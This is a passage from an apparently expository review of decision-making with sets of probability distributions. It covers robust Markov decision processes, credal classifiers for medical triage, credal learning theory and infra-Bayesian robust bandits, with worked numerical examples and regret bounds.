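Greenberg had in mind the US-mediated talks between Israel and Egypt after the 1973 war. Sass cites Henry Kissinger's account that both countries feared punishment if the talks broke down, and takes this as first evidence for the theory. But Kissinger's account would also fit two countries with precise beliefs, each convinced that it would be the one punished. Sass acknowledges that other theories can explain peace without Knightian uncertainty. They can do this by assuming that the countries disagree about what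 C would do, whereas in the Ellsberg equilibrium both countries have the same correct information about the urn but fear opposite ends of its range.

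## How do planning and prediction systems use sets of distributions?

Planning and prediction programs usually have to work with unknown odds because their data are limited or because conditions have changed since the data were collected, rather than because someone made the odds unknown on purpose, as Greenberg's superpower did.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of planning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ given s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The highest expected reward the agent can earn from each state, v(s), satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

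v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ given s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

*Value iteration* solves the equation by starting from a guess for v, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values.

A program that estimates the probabilities from data may find a plan that is best for its estimates but poor if they are slightly wrong. A *robust* MDP replaces each distribution with a credal set C(s, a), and the program applies maximin at every step. This is the *robust Bellman equation*:

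v(s) = max over a of min over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

If the sets come from probability intervals, the model is an *interval* MDP and the minimum is easy to find. The program gives every next state its lower probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper probabilities. Value iteration still works because each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ.

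Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such a plan has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case value or more if the procedure that builds the sets has a 95% chance of capturing the true probabilities.

### A robot crossing a road

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, describe a robot that has two time steps to get from one point to another through an intermediate point. Each move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a failed move leaves the robot where it was. Suppose the robot is crossing a road and can move or wait at each time step. It scores 0 if it ends where it started, −10 if it ends in the middle and 15 if it reaches the far side, with no discounting.

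| Position | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 (wait) | 3 (move) |
| Middle | −10 | 5 (move) | 11 (move) |
| Far side | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With one step left, moving from the start is worth −10p, which is −9 in the worst case, p = 0.9, so the robot waits. Moving from the middle is worth 15p − 10(1 − p), which is 5 in the worst case, p = 0.6. With two steps left, moving from the start leads to a value of 5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its worst case is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The robot should therefore move from the start, and wait there if that first move fails.

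Now suppose the robot cannot wait once it has set out. After a failed first move it has to try again, which is worth −9, so setting out is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 9 = −0.6, and the robot stays at home. This calculation uses a success probability of 0.9 for a second attempt from the start but 0.6 for a move from the middle. If one unknown p governs every move, setting out is worth

15p² − 10 · 2p(1 − p) = 35p² − 20p,

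which is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.6. The robot should then cross. If both moves depend on the same worn motor, the robust Bellman equation is too cautious, because it lets the motor work well exactly when success would leave the robot in the road.

The difference disappears if the same end of the interval is worst for every move. If the robot cares only about reaching the far side, its worst-case chance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 whether or not the moves share a probability. In Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, the programmer must specify which unknowns are shared by naming each one. Choices with the same name must have the same probability.

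### What rectangularity buys

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, which here means that nature can choose each state's transition probabilities independently of the other states', so the program can look for the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, nature's problem is then an ordinary MDP whose actions are the transition probabilities.

Some models also let nature choose a distribution separately for each action. The planner then gains nothing by randomising, since a mixture of actions is worth the average of their separate worst cases. In other models, the actions in a state can share an unknown, as the bets on heads and tails in the bent coin example both depend on p, and the planner may do better by randomising.

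Convexity also affects whether memory helps. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, and the agent does not know which. Without memory, it can do no better than toss a coin each time. With memory, it can try one action and then know which to choose, which in Grand-Clément's example earns about 1.8 times as much reward if γ = 0.9. But if the set also contains all the probabilities in between, then in the worst case both actions succeed half the time, so the agent learns nothing from its first try and memory does not help.

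Without rectangularity, even computing a fixed policy's worst-case performance is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément's proof uses a map of one-way roads. A traveller with no choices to make earns a reward on each visit home, and nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads into each place must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out. If the map has a tour that visits every other place once before returning home, nature minimises the traveller's reward by sending them on it. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-hard.

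*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that, even with rectangular sets of transition probabilities, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if nature can also choose from a list of cost functions, each of which covers all the states at once. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with Bellman-type equations in general. A planner whose unknowns are linked therefore often has to choose between an exact model that it cannot solve and a rectangular one that exaggerates the danger.

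Robust MDPs date back to 1973. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the first efficient methods, for problems with a separate set for each state and action. For sets in which the actions share an error budget, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes the update faster by reducing it to a small number of projection problems, each of which finds the nearest distribution that meets a constraint. The usual convergence argument fails for one family of non-rectangular sets, so *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops a different formulation for them. All these methods take the credal sets as given, and learning the sets while acting is a separate problem.

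### Classifiers that output a set

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a patient's record, to one of several labels. Most neural networks output a single distribution over the labels, while a *credal classifier* outputs a credal set. *Imprecise Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Chau, 2026) lists Thierry Denœux's evidential neural networks (2000) and Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier (2002) among the first credal classifiers.

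The simplest way to get a set is to train several networks on the same data and take either the convex hull of their predictions or the range of probabilities they give each label. Suppose three networks give a patient these probabilities of being healthy, having flu and having sepsis: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). If a correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, maximality rules out sepsis, because "healthy" is more likely under every distribution. It permits the other two labels, so the classifier returns "healthy or flu". If the classifier can also refer the patient to a doctor, which is worth 0.5, maximin chooses the referral, because the expected value of "healthy" could be as low as 0.4 and that of "flu" as low as 0.3.

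A classifier with a single distribution can abstain when no label is likely enough. A credal classifier can also abstain when its probabilities are unreliable, even if their average favours one label.

Ensembles can understate uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, because networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions for inputs unlike that data. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of blood cells and tested them on breast scans. The scans should get more uncertain predictions than the blood cells, but with one ensemble method, this happened in only about 2.5% of random pairings of a scan with a blood cell image.

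*Relative likelihood* makes the size of the set depend on the evidence. Like the Alpha Cut rule in the coin-betting game, it discards any model that assigns the data less than α times the probability that the best model assigns them. If a car has crossed a stretch of road n times without a crash, the remaining crash probabilities range from 0 to 1 − α^(1/n). With α = 0.15, the upper limit is 0.85 after one crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

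Nobody can check every possible neural network in this way. Löhr and colleagues therefore apply the test to the distributions over labels for one input x. Their method, CreWare, counts the training examples that resemble x in the network's internal representation and weights each by its similarity. Let e be the total weight and p̂ the weighted share of each label. The method finds the distributions p with

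D(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e,

where D is relative entropy, and uses the range they give each label. An input unlike the training data has a small e and so gets a wide set. In the test with the blood cells, the breast scan got the more uncertain prediction in about 98% of comparisons.

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels instead of a set of distributions. The method scores how badly each true label in held-out data fits the model's prediction, then picks a cutoff that about 95% of the scores fall within. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is within the cutoff. If the input comes from the same source as the held-out data, the returned set contains the true label with probability at least 95%. If this guarantee held for each input separately, the true distribution would belong to the credal set of distributions that give the returned labels a total probability of at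 least 0.95. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so the method may be right 99% of the time for typical patients and far less often for unusual ones.

### Avoiding rare disasters

The safest action depends on the costs of mistakes. Löhr and colleagues simulated a hospital triage problem with these costs:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
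| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Suppose a method returns "healthy or flu" for a patient, and the true condition is one of these with probability 95%. Sending the patient home has the lowest worst-case loss over the two labels, which is 4. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that the worst case over such a set bounds the loss with the same probability, so here the loss is at most 4 with probability 95%. The remaining 5% of cases could all be sepsis, with a loss of 20, and this kind of guarantee doesn't account for how bad those cases are.

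Löhr and colleagues instead aim to reduce *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. If v is the loss at which that worst fraction begins, only the excess over v matters. Given a credal set C(x) for the input, their rule picks the action a with the smallest value of

max over q in C(x) of E_q[ max(cost of a − v, 0) ].

This is maximin applied to the excess cost. The program chooses v by trying different values on held-out data.

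For example, suppose a patient is either healthy or septic, the probability of sepsis is between 0 and 0.3, and v = 6.

| Action | Highest expected cost | Highest expected excess over 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 6 | 4.2 |
| Treat for flu | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 2 |

The new rule selects intensive care for the patient, whereas ordinary maximin selects discharge. The set of distributions protects against wrong probabilities, and the threshold adds protection against unlikely but terrible outcomes even when the probabilities are right.

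The simulation made one group of 120 septic patients look unusual and included only about 6 of them in the training data. A standard network that minimised expected cost had an average cost of 1.63 and a tail cost (conditional value-at-risk) of 10.2. The new method reduced the tail cost to 6.7 but raised the average to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the network's single distribution or to an ensemble's credal sets also reduced the tail cost, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at about three times the average cost.

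The advantage depended on data being scarce. When the training data included 30 of the unusual septic patients, the standard network's tail cost fell to 7.4, and the ensemble's sets did slightly better than the new ones (6.36 against 6.49).

In another test, a program planned a drive from recorded data. A short route crossed three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and earned an average reward of 20.4 despite crashing on 27% of drives. A safe detour earned 14. A planner that maximised expected reward using the observed crash rates crashed on about 27% of drives. A planner that minimised conditional value-at-risk with the same estimates also drove into the hazard when the data contained no crashes there, because it estimated the crash probability as zero. The planner that used credal sets never crashed, no matter how few observations of the hazard the data contained.

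Here, Löhr and colleagues' approach gave up nearly a third of the short route's average reward, although they say it sacrifices little in expected performance. On a larger map the loss was only about 3%. The detour looked safe only because the data included 1,000 crossings of each ordinary cell. Even then, the worst-case chance of a crash somewhere on the detour was 4.6%. With fewer crossings, small doubts about many safe cells could have made the detour look worse than the hazard.

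The comparison shows that a credal set is better than treating "no crash so far" as "no chance of a crash", but not that a single distribution must fail. After eight safe crossings, a Bayesian who began with a flat prior would put the crash probability at 10%, which is a reason for caution if the worst outcomes matter most. None of the three planners estimated the crash probability this way.

The researchers also tested the method on tissue images with five levels of added corruption. They compared it with two training methods designed to reduce tail losses and with an ensemble that used their rule. At every level, the new method's tail loss was no higher than that of any of these alternatives, and its average loss was also lower under heavy corruption. These results used logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. With a bounded loss, the gap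 did not grow with corruption in the same way.

### Guarantees when the data source changes

Learning theory usually assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) instead start with several training sets, each from a different source, such as a hospital. One way they build a credal set is to fit a distribution to each training set, allow for some contamination by any other distribution, and take the convex hull of the results. They then assume that the next source's distribution lies in this set.

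Their simplest theorem concerns a finite list H of candidate models, at least one of which makes no errors under P. An analyst draws n examples from P and picks the model with the fewest errors on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate under P is at most

[log|H| + log(1/δ)] / n.

This classical bound needs no credal set. The credal set tightens it by replacing |H| with the number of models that make errors under at least one of the set's extreme distributions. With 1,000 models, 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the classical bound is 2.0%. If only 100 of the models make such errors, the tighter bound is 1.5%. The gain is modest because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of models.

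The theorem assumes that the analyst fits the model to examples from the new source, so it does not guarantee that a model trained at the old hospitals will work at the next one. When a model is fitted under one distribution in the set and used under another, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter to the bound on the error rate. The diameter is the largest difference between the probabilities that two members of the set give to the same event. A diameter of 0.3 raises the bound by 30 percentage points, so a wide set makes the guarantee nearly useless.

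Other theorems don't assume a perfect model and allow infinitely many candidates. In the infinite case, the credal bound is looser than the classical bound for the true distribution, but it holds for every distribution in the set, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing which is true. All the results measure error by counting wrong labels, so a missed case of sepsis counts the same as any other mistake. They also don't establish how often a set built from past data contains the next distribution.

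Later work deals with parts of this problem. Chau describes statistical tests, published in 2025, that use samples to compare credal sets. Löhr and colleagues tested their predicted sets on images labelled by many people, counting how often the distribution of human labels fell inside the set. Their method performed competitively, but they say it is still an open question whether such sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

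### Safe but useless

How often a credal set contains the true distribution means little without a measure of the set's width. A set of all distributions always contains the true one but is useless for choosing between labels. Löhr and colleagues found that as they widened their sets, the predictions approached equal probabilities for all labels. These predictions did well on tail loss but badly on average loss. In the triage problem, sending everyone to intensive care has a tail loss of 8, lower than the standard network's 10.2, but an average loss of about 5.8 per patient.

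*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes a score that adds the distance between the prediction and the correct label to λ times a measure of the set's imprecision. This penalises wide sets, but the ranking of methods can depend on the choice of λ. The right penalty depends on how much a vague answer matters in the application. A radiologist may not mind a shortlist of two diagnoses, but a self-driving car has to choose one direction.

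Researchers often judge credal classifiers by whether their sets are wider for images from a different dataset, as in the test with breast scans. Löhr and colleagues cite an argument that this is the wrong test for most classifiers, because their uncertainty is about the image's label, not its source. A photograph from a new camera may come from a different distribution and still clearly show a dog, and an image from the original dataset may be too blurred for anyone to label.

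Scores on this test can also be a poor guide to how well a method supports decisions. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the new method ranked a photograph from a related dataset as more uncertain than one from CIFAR-10 in 93% of comparisons, and an ensemble method did so in 92%. In the triage problem, where both methods used the same decision rule, the ensemble's average loss was about three times the new method's.

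## Can an agent learn when no model it holds is exactly true?

An agent that must learn its credal sets while acting faces a difficulty that doesn't arise in planning, because most learning theory assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

### Realizability

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Suppose this holds for a Bayesian who starts with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. The Bayesian then assigns any sequence of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. The log-probabilities therefore differ by at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, in the true hypothesis's favor, however long the sequence. The average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

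The same arithmetic holds for the best hypothesis on a list of false ones, but it then guarantees very little about decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies again, with Alice trying to match. She thinks Bob plays heads with an independent chance of either 0.6 or 0.4 in each round. In fact Bob can predict her and always plays the opposite, so she loses every round. Bob plays heads and tails equally often, so the evidence never favours either hypothesis for long, and before each round Alice still thinks she has at least an even chance of winning. She could have won half the rounds by tossing a coin that Bob could not predict, but under her beliefs the toss never looks better than her best guess.

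An agent that acts in the physical world cannot expect any of its models to be exactly true (realizability). *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. Other agents make the problem worse, as in the grain-of-truth problem, where each player's way of learning falls outside the strategies the other considers.

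### Competing with the best fixed choice

An *agnostic* guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best member of a fixed list of strategies. The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. In the adversarial version, the rewards can change from round to round in any way. Algorithms such as Exp3 randomise their choices so that over T rounds they earn at most about √(KT) less than the best single action. If Bob could not see how Alice's random choices came out, such an algorithm would let her win about half the rounds or more in a long game, because at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" wins half the rounds or more against any sequence of moves.

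The guarantee is much weaker when there are many actions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. If the program sets four light durations across two intersections, and each duration has 60 possible values, there are about 13 million actions. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall √(K/T) drops to 0.1 only after more than a billion days. Adversarial methods can handle huge sets of actions if the reward varies smoothly with the action, for example linearly. The reward in the traffic example may not vary smoothly, because drivers may suddenly change their route when a red light passes some length.

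The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later states. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues (2021) showing that in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Kosoy and Pathak also note that even when the task is only to predict labels from examples, some natural problems are computationally easy under realizability but intractable without it.

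A different approach keeps the false hypotheses and adds to the regret bound a penalty proportional to T and to the error of the best hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state, but realistic approximations tend to fail badly outside the region they were made for.

### Models that leave something open

A *robust model* M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. It is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in M(a), where a is the action taken. Within M(a), the distribution may depend in any way on the action and on everything that happened before. Several robust models can be true at once, since one may be less specific than another.

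In Kosoy's traffic example, people in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Leisure trips average 800 a day and trips on the crossing road average 200, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. A robust model fixes the two averages and leaves the split unspecified. The learner does not know the averages at the start, so it has one hypothesis for each possible pair of values.

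The *robust bandit game* repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks an action a, here the timing of the lights.
2. Nature sees the action and picks any distribution in M(a), for example one in which everyone goes to the cinema.
3. The learner sees an outcome o drawn from this distribution, here the number of trips on each road.
4. The learner receives the reward r(a, o), which it can calculate. Here that is minus the total time that drivers spend at red lights.

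If the learner wants to randomise, a mixture counts as an action, and nature sees the mixture but not how the toss comes out. Write v_M(a) for the lowest expected reward that any distribution in M(a) gives to action a, and V_M for the highest value of v_M(a) over all actions. V_M is what an agent that knew M could guarantee itself in each round. *Maximin regret* is the gap between that guarantee and what the learner obtained:

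T · V_M − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose both sets of lights run on a 60-second cycle, with each direction green for at least 6 seconds. If a road's light is red for a fraction b of the cycle, a driver on that road waits 30b² seconds on average. The table gives total waiting time in seconds per day.

| Share of the cycle that is red | All to the beach | Even split | All to the cinema |
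|---|---|---|---|
| Beach road ½, cinema road ½ | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Beach road ⅓, cinema road ⅓ | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Beach road 0.2, cinema road 0.9 | 4,860 | 14,100 | 23,340 |

The second row has the best worst case, so V_M is −8,000. A learner that uses the timing in the first row has a regret of 1,000 seconds a day.

### Is the benchmark too low?

If everyone always goes to the beach, a learner could use the second row's timing forever and have no regret, although the third row's timing would cut waiting by nearly 40%. A robust model that leaves more open guarantees less, so its guarantee is easier to match. Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one and describes that as the tradeoff for weaker assumptions.

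Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer, which uses the fact that many models can be true together. A learner with low regret on every model in its class has low regret on every true one, so

average reward ≥ (the highest V_M of any true model M) − (regret bound)/T.

If the class also contains the model in which all 800 trips go to the beach, and that model is true, the learner's average waiting time must approach 4,860 seconds or less. The learner does not need to know in advance which of the true models is most useful. It still cannot benefit from a regularity that no model in its class describes, and adding models usually makes learning slower.

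Stricter benchmarks can be impossible to meet. In *Learning Against Nature* (2026), an adversary chooses the quality of the data from which a decision-maker forms beliefs, and her regret stays positive even with infinite data. Maximin regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent with one that knows the true model but not what nature will do within it.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

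A class of robust models is *learnable* in the infra-Bayesian sense if some learner's average regret shrinks to zero on every model in the class. Appel and Kosoy use a stricter definition that requires total regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T^q for some q below 1. To find out which classes meet this definition, they extend work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on ordinary models, in which each action has a single distribution.

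A good action should either earn a high reward or reveal something about the environment. Suppose the learner has an estimate M̂ of how the environment behaves, and some models in the class predict more reward than M̂ does. Such a model does little harm if the learner's actions will soon show whether it is wrong. The danger comes from models that predict more reward but agree with M̂ about everything the learner will observe.

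Measuring agreement takes some care when models contain credal sets. For two distributions, Appel and Kosoy use the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)ν(o)), where the sum runs over outcomes o.

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. For sets, they define an asymmetric distance:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

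The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0 whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, the distance from a fair coin to the set of coins with a chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7 is 0, because no data from a fair coin could count against that set. The distance in the other direction is positive, because repeated flips of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would eventually show that it is not fair.

The *decision-estimation coefficient* of a class, for an estimate M̂ and a tolerance ε, is

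min over p of max over μ of E[V_M − v_M̂(a)], subject to E[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is the learner's distribution over actions, and μ assigns weights that sum to at most 1 to the models in the class. Both expectations are sums over models and actions, weighted by μ and p. The learner picks p to keep the gap between promised and predicted reward small, even for the models that make it largest among those its actions would hardly distinguish from M̂. The coefficient for the whole class is the value for the worst possible estimate.

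Suppose there are two actions, each with a reward of either 1 or 0. Under one model, action 1 has a probability of at least 0.9 of giving reward 1, and the probability for action 2 is unknown. The second model swaps the two actions. The current estimate gives both actions a probability of 0.5, so the best guaranteed expected reward under each model is 0.4 higher than the estimate predicts. If the learner only ever takes action 1, it never tests the second model, and the coefficient is 0.4. If it takes each action half the time, the average squared distance from the estimate to either model is about 0.053. With ε² = 0.01, the weights can then add up to at most 0.19, and the coefficient falls to about 0.08.

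An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions recomputes the best p in every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, let β limit the total squared distance between its estimates and any true model, and let α limit the total amount by which they overstate the reward. With ε = √(β/T), the algorithm's regret on a true model is at most

2T · (coefficient) + α + 2Tδ.

If β grows only logarithmically and the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows roughly as √T. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but there is a gap between it and the upper bound. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). The two bounds still determine which classes are learnable in their sense, provided that the learner can estimate well enough. A class is then learnable if and only if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some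 power of ε.

### A prediction market as the estimator

Bayes' rule cannot supply the estimates directly, because a robust model gives an outcome a range of probabilities instead of a single likelihood. Appel and Kosoy use a simulated prediction market. Each robust model has a bettor with some wealth, and the market forecasts a single distribution over outcomes for each action. A bettor bets against the market whenever the forecast lies outside its model's credal set. If m is the forecast and μ is the closest distribution in the credal set, the bettor's wealth after outcome o is multiplied by

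√(μ(o)/m(o)) + D²(m, μ).

This factor averages 1 if the outcomes follow the market's forecast, so the bet is fair at market prices. If the model is true and the forecast lies outside its set, the factor averages more than 1, so the bettor tends to gain. The program chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. A bettor with a true model therefore cannot go on profiting, since it would end up with more than all the wealth, and so the forecasts cannot stay far outside its set for long. With a finite class H, the total squared distance is at most

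β = log(2|H|/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, this is 10.6, whatever the number of rounds. The limit is close to the one for Bayesian updating, but the models no longer have to describe the environment completely.

The market also needs a pessimist, a separate bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Suppose a true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action really earns 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast lies inside the model's credal set, so that model's bettor has no reason to bet against it, and without the pessimist the learner would keep overestimating its reward. The pessimist limits the total overestimate, α, to about √T. *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, a forum post that announced the results, stresses that the pessimist only keeps the forecasts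 from being too optimistic about what actually happens, and does not make the market assume the worst.

The post also connects the method to Garrabrant induction, a theory in which a market of traders sets probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In both, the prices prevent any trader from making unlimited profits.

For an infinite class of models, Appel and Kosoy pick a finite number of representatives and slightly enlarge their credal sets, so that whichever model in the class is true, at least one enlarged model is also true. The added imprecision covers the error from replacing a model with a representative and does not express distrust of the environment.

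### Two sets of bounds

Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to two previously studied problems. The first is *tabular* robust reinforcement learning, in which the learner plays T episodes of H steps in a robust Markov decision process with S states and A actions, and treats every state separately. The second is the *linear* robust bandit, which generalizes the traffic problem. Each of its models consists of linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. Z and W are the numbers of dimensions needed to describe the class of models and the equations, respectively. R measures how badly conditioned the equations are, and s measures how sharply they cut through the set of all distributions. The bounds omit constants and logarithms.

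| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular robust reinforcement learning | H²(SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) (Tian and colleagues) | H√(S³AT) |
| Linear robust bandits | Z²(1/s + 1)R√(WT) (Kosoy) | Z(1/s + 1)R√(WT) |

For linear bandits, the new bound is lower than the earlier one at every horizon, and it matches the linear dependence on dimension in the theory of ordinary linear bandits. For reinforcement learning, one of the two factors of H in the earlier bound comes from a different limit on the rewards. With that factor removed from the earlier bound, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions.

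Equations are also easier to learn than inequalities. "The leisure trips average 800" is an equation and "at least 700 people go to the beach" is an inequality, but people can often defend only an inequality. Kosoy describes a family of models that approaches a class of inequalities in D dimensions, for which regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). In 21 dimensions this is T^0.9, so learning is extremely slow. The family has infinitely many actions, and the result does not cover every class of inequalities. In tabular reinforcement learning, Appel and Kosoy replace each model with a simpler one that has a single inequality for each state, about one recommended action.

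Appel and Kosoy's improvements do not come with efficient algorithms. Nobody had yet found one for linear robust bandits either, and Kosoy guessed in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that this was probably because nobody had tried. Kosoy also wrote there that the original work on these bandits was useful as a test of whether robust learning needs too much data.

### Learning in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an efficient algorithm for one version of the linear problem. An action is a vector in one ball, an outcome is a vector in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each model consists of linear equations that relate the action to the expected outcome. The set of solutions to these equations must cut through the outcome ball at an angle rather than graze its surface, because otherwise a tiny error in the equations could greatly change the guaranteed reward.

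The equations hold exactly when the vector w = (1, x, y) lies in some subspace L, so learning the model means learning L. The learner may never find all of L, because nature may never use some of its directions, but unused directions cannot hurt the learner. If the learner could observe expected outcomes exactly, it could add each new direction to its estimate of L as it saw it. Since outcomes are noisy, it instead keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in the others. The ellipsoid is the set of vectors w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1, where V is a matrix that the learner updates.

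Their first algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n and does the following in each block:

1. For each action x, it treats an outcome y as possible if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. If some action has no possible outcome, it picks that action in order to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the action whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
2. It plays this action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
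3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many outcomes that nature could produce, so the learner is optimistic about its guarantees, which encourages it to explore. Either the chosen action does about as well as the learner hoped, or the outcomes reveal a new direction.

A block that enlarges the ellipsoid may go badly and cost up to about n. But each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, and the volume can't grow without limit, so only about log n blocks are of this kind. In any other block, the average outcome was one that the learner had allowed for. The noise in an average of n outcomes is about 1/√n, so the learner earns at most about 1/√n less per round than the true guarantee, or √n less over the block. With T/n blocks, these losses add up to T/√n. Ignoring logarithms,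 the total regret is therefore at most of the order of

n + T/√n.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are equal when n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner would use blocks of 10,000 rounds, and its regret would also be of order 10,000.

The weakness of this algorithm is that it finishes a block even when the first few outcomes already lie far outside the ellipsoid. The second algorithm gives every outcome a penalty p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, which grows with its distance from what the learner has seen, and picks the action with the highest value of

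min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ].

The learner recalculates the average outcome ȳ after every round. A block ends once k · p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where k is the number of rounds in the block, so very surprising outcomes end it at once and mildly surprising ones take longer. The regret from a block of k rounds is at most about λ + k/λ. There are about log T blocks, so the total regret is at most about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this is of order 1,000 instead of 10,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with this limit.

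Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which improved the bound to √T.

Choosing an action is the hard part of the computation, because the learner has to maximise a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. Daniel Bienstock showed how to solve such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

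### Small changes that make learning intractable

Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of the problem the efficient algorithm solves are NP-hard. Therefore, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret of order T^q with q below 1 for all of them unless many famously hard problems have efficient solutions.

- **Outcomes in a simplex.** If the ball of outcomes becomes a simplex, the set of all distributions over finitely many results, even finding the best action for a known model is NP-hard. The proof turns the choice of action into the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.
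- **Actions in a polytope.** The problem is also NP-hard if the actions form a cube or another flat-sided shape with many corners. If they form a simplex, it is easy, because a simplex has few corners and the learner can run Exp3 on them.
- **Equations that depend more on the action.** In the efficient case, the action shifts the equations but does not change the coefficients of the outcome. If it can change them, the problem is NP-hard even when both sets are balls.

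The simplex result is the most discouraging because a simplex is the natural way to represent a finite list of possible outcomes. But these are worst-case results, and an algorithm could still do well on problems that arise in practice.

Another example shows that efficient planning is not enough for efficient learning. Each model corresponds to a hidden group of k people, and the best action is to name that group, so planning is trivial once the learner knows the model. In every round, nature shows the learner the same chart of who knows whom. The chart is consistent with any group of k people who all know one another, and naming such a group earns the full reward. To achieve low regret, the learner must therefore solve the clique problem, which is NP-hard, and seeing the same chart again does not make it easier.

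### Larger worlds

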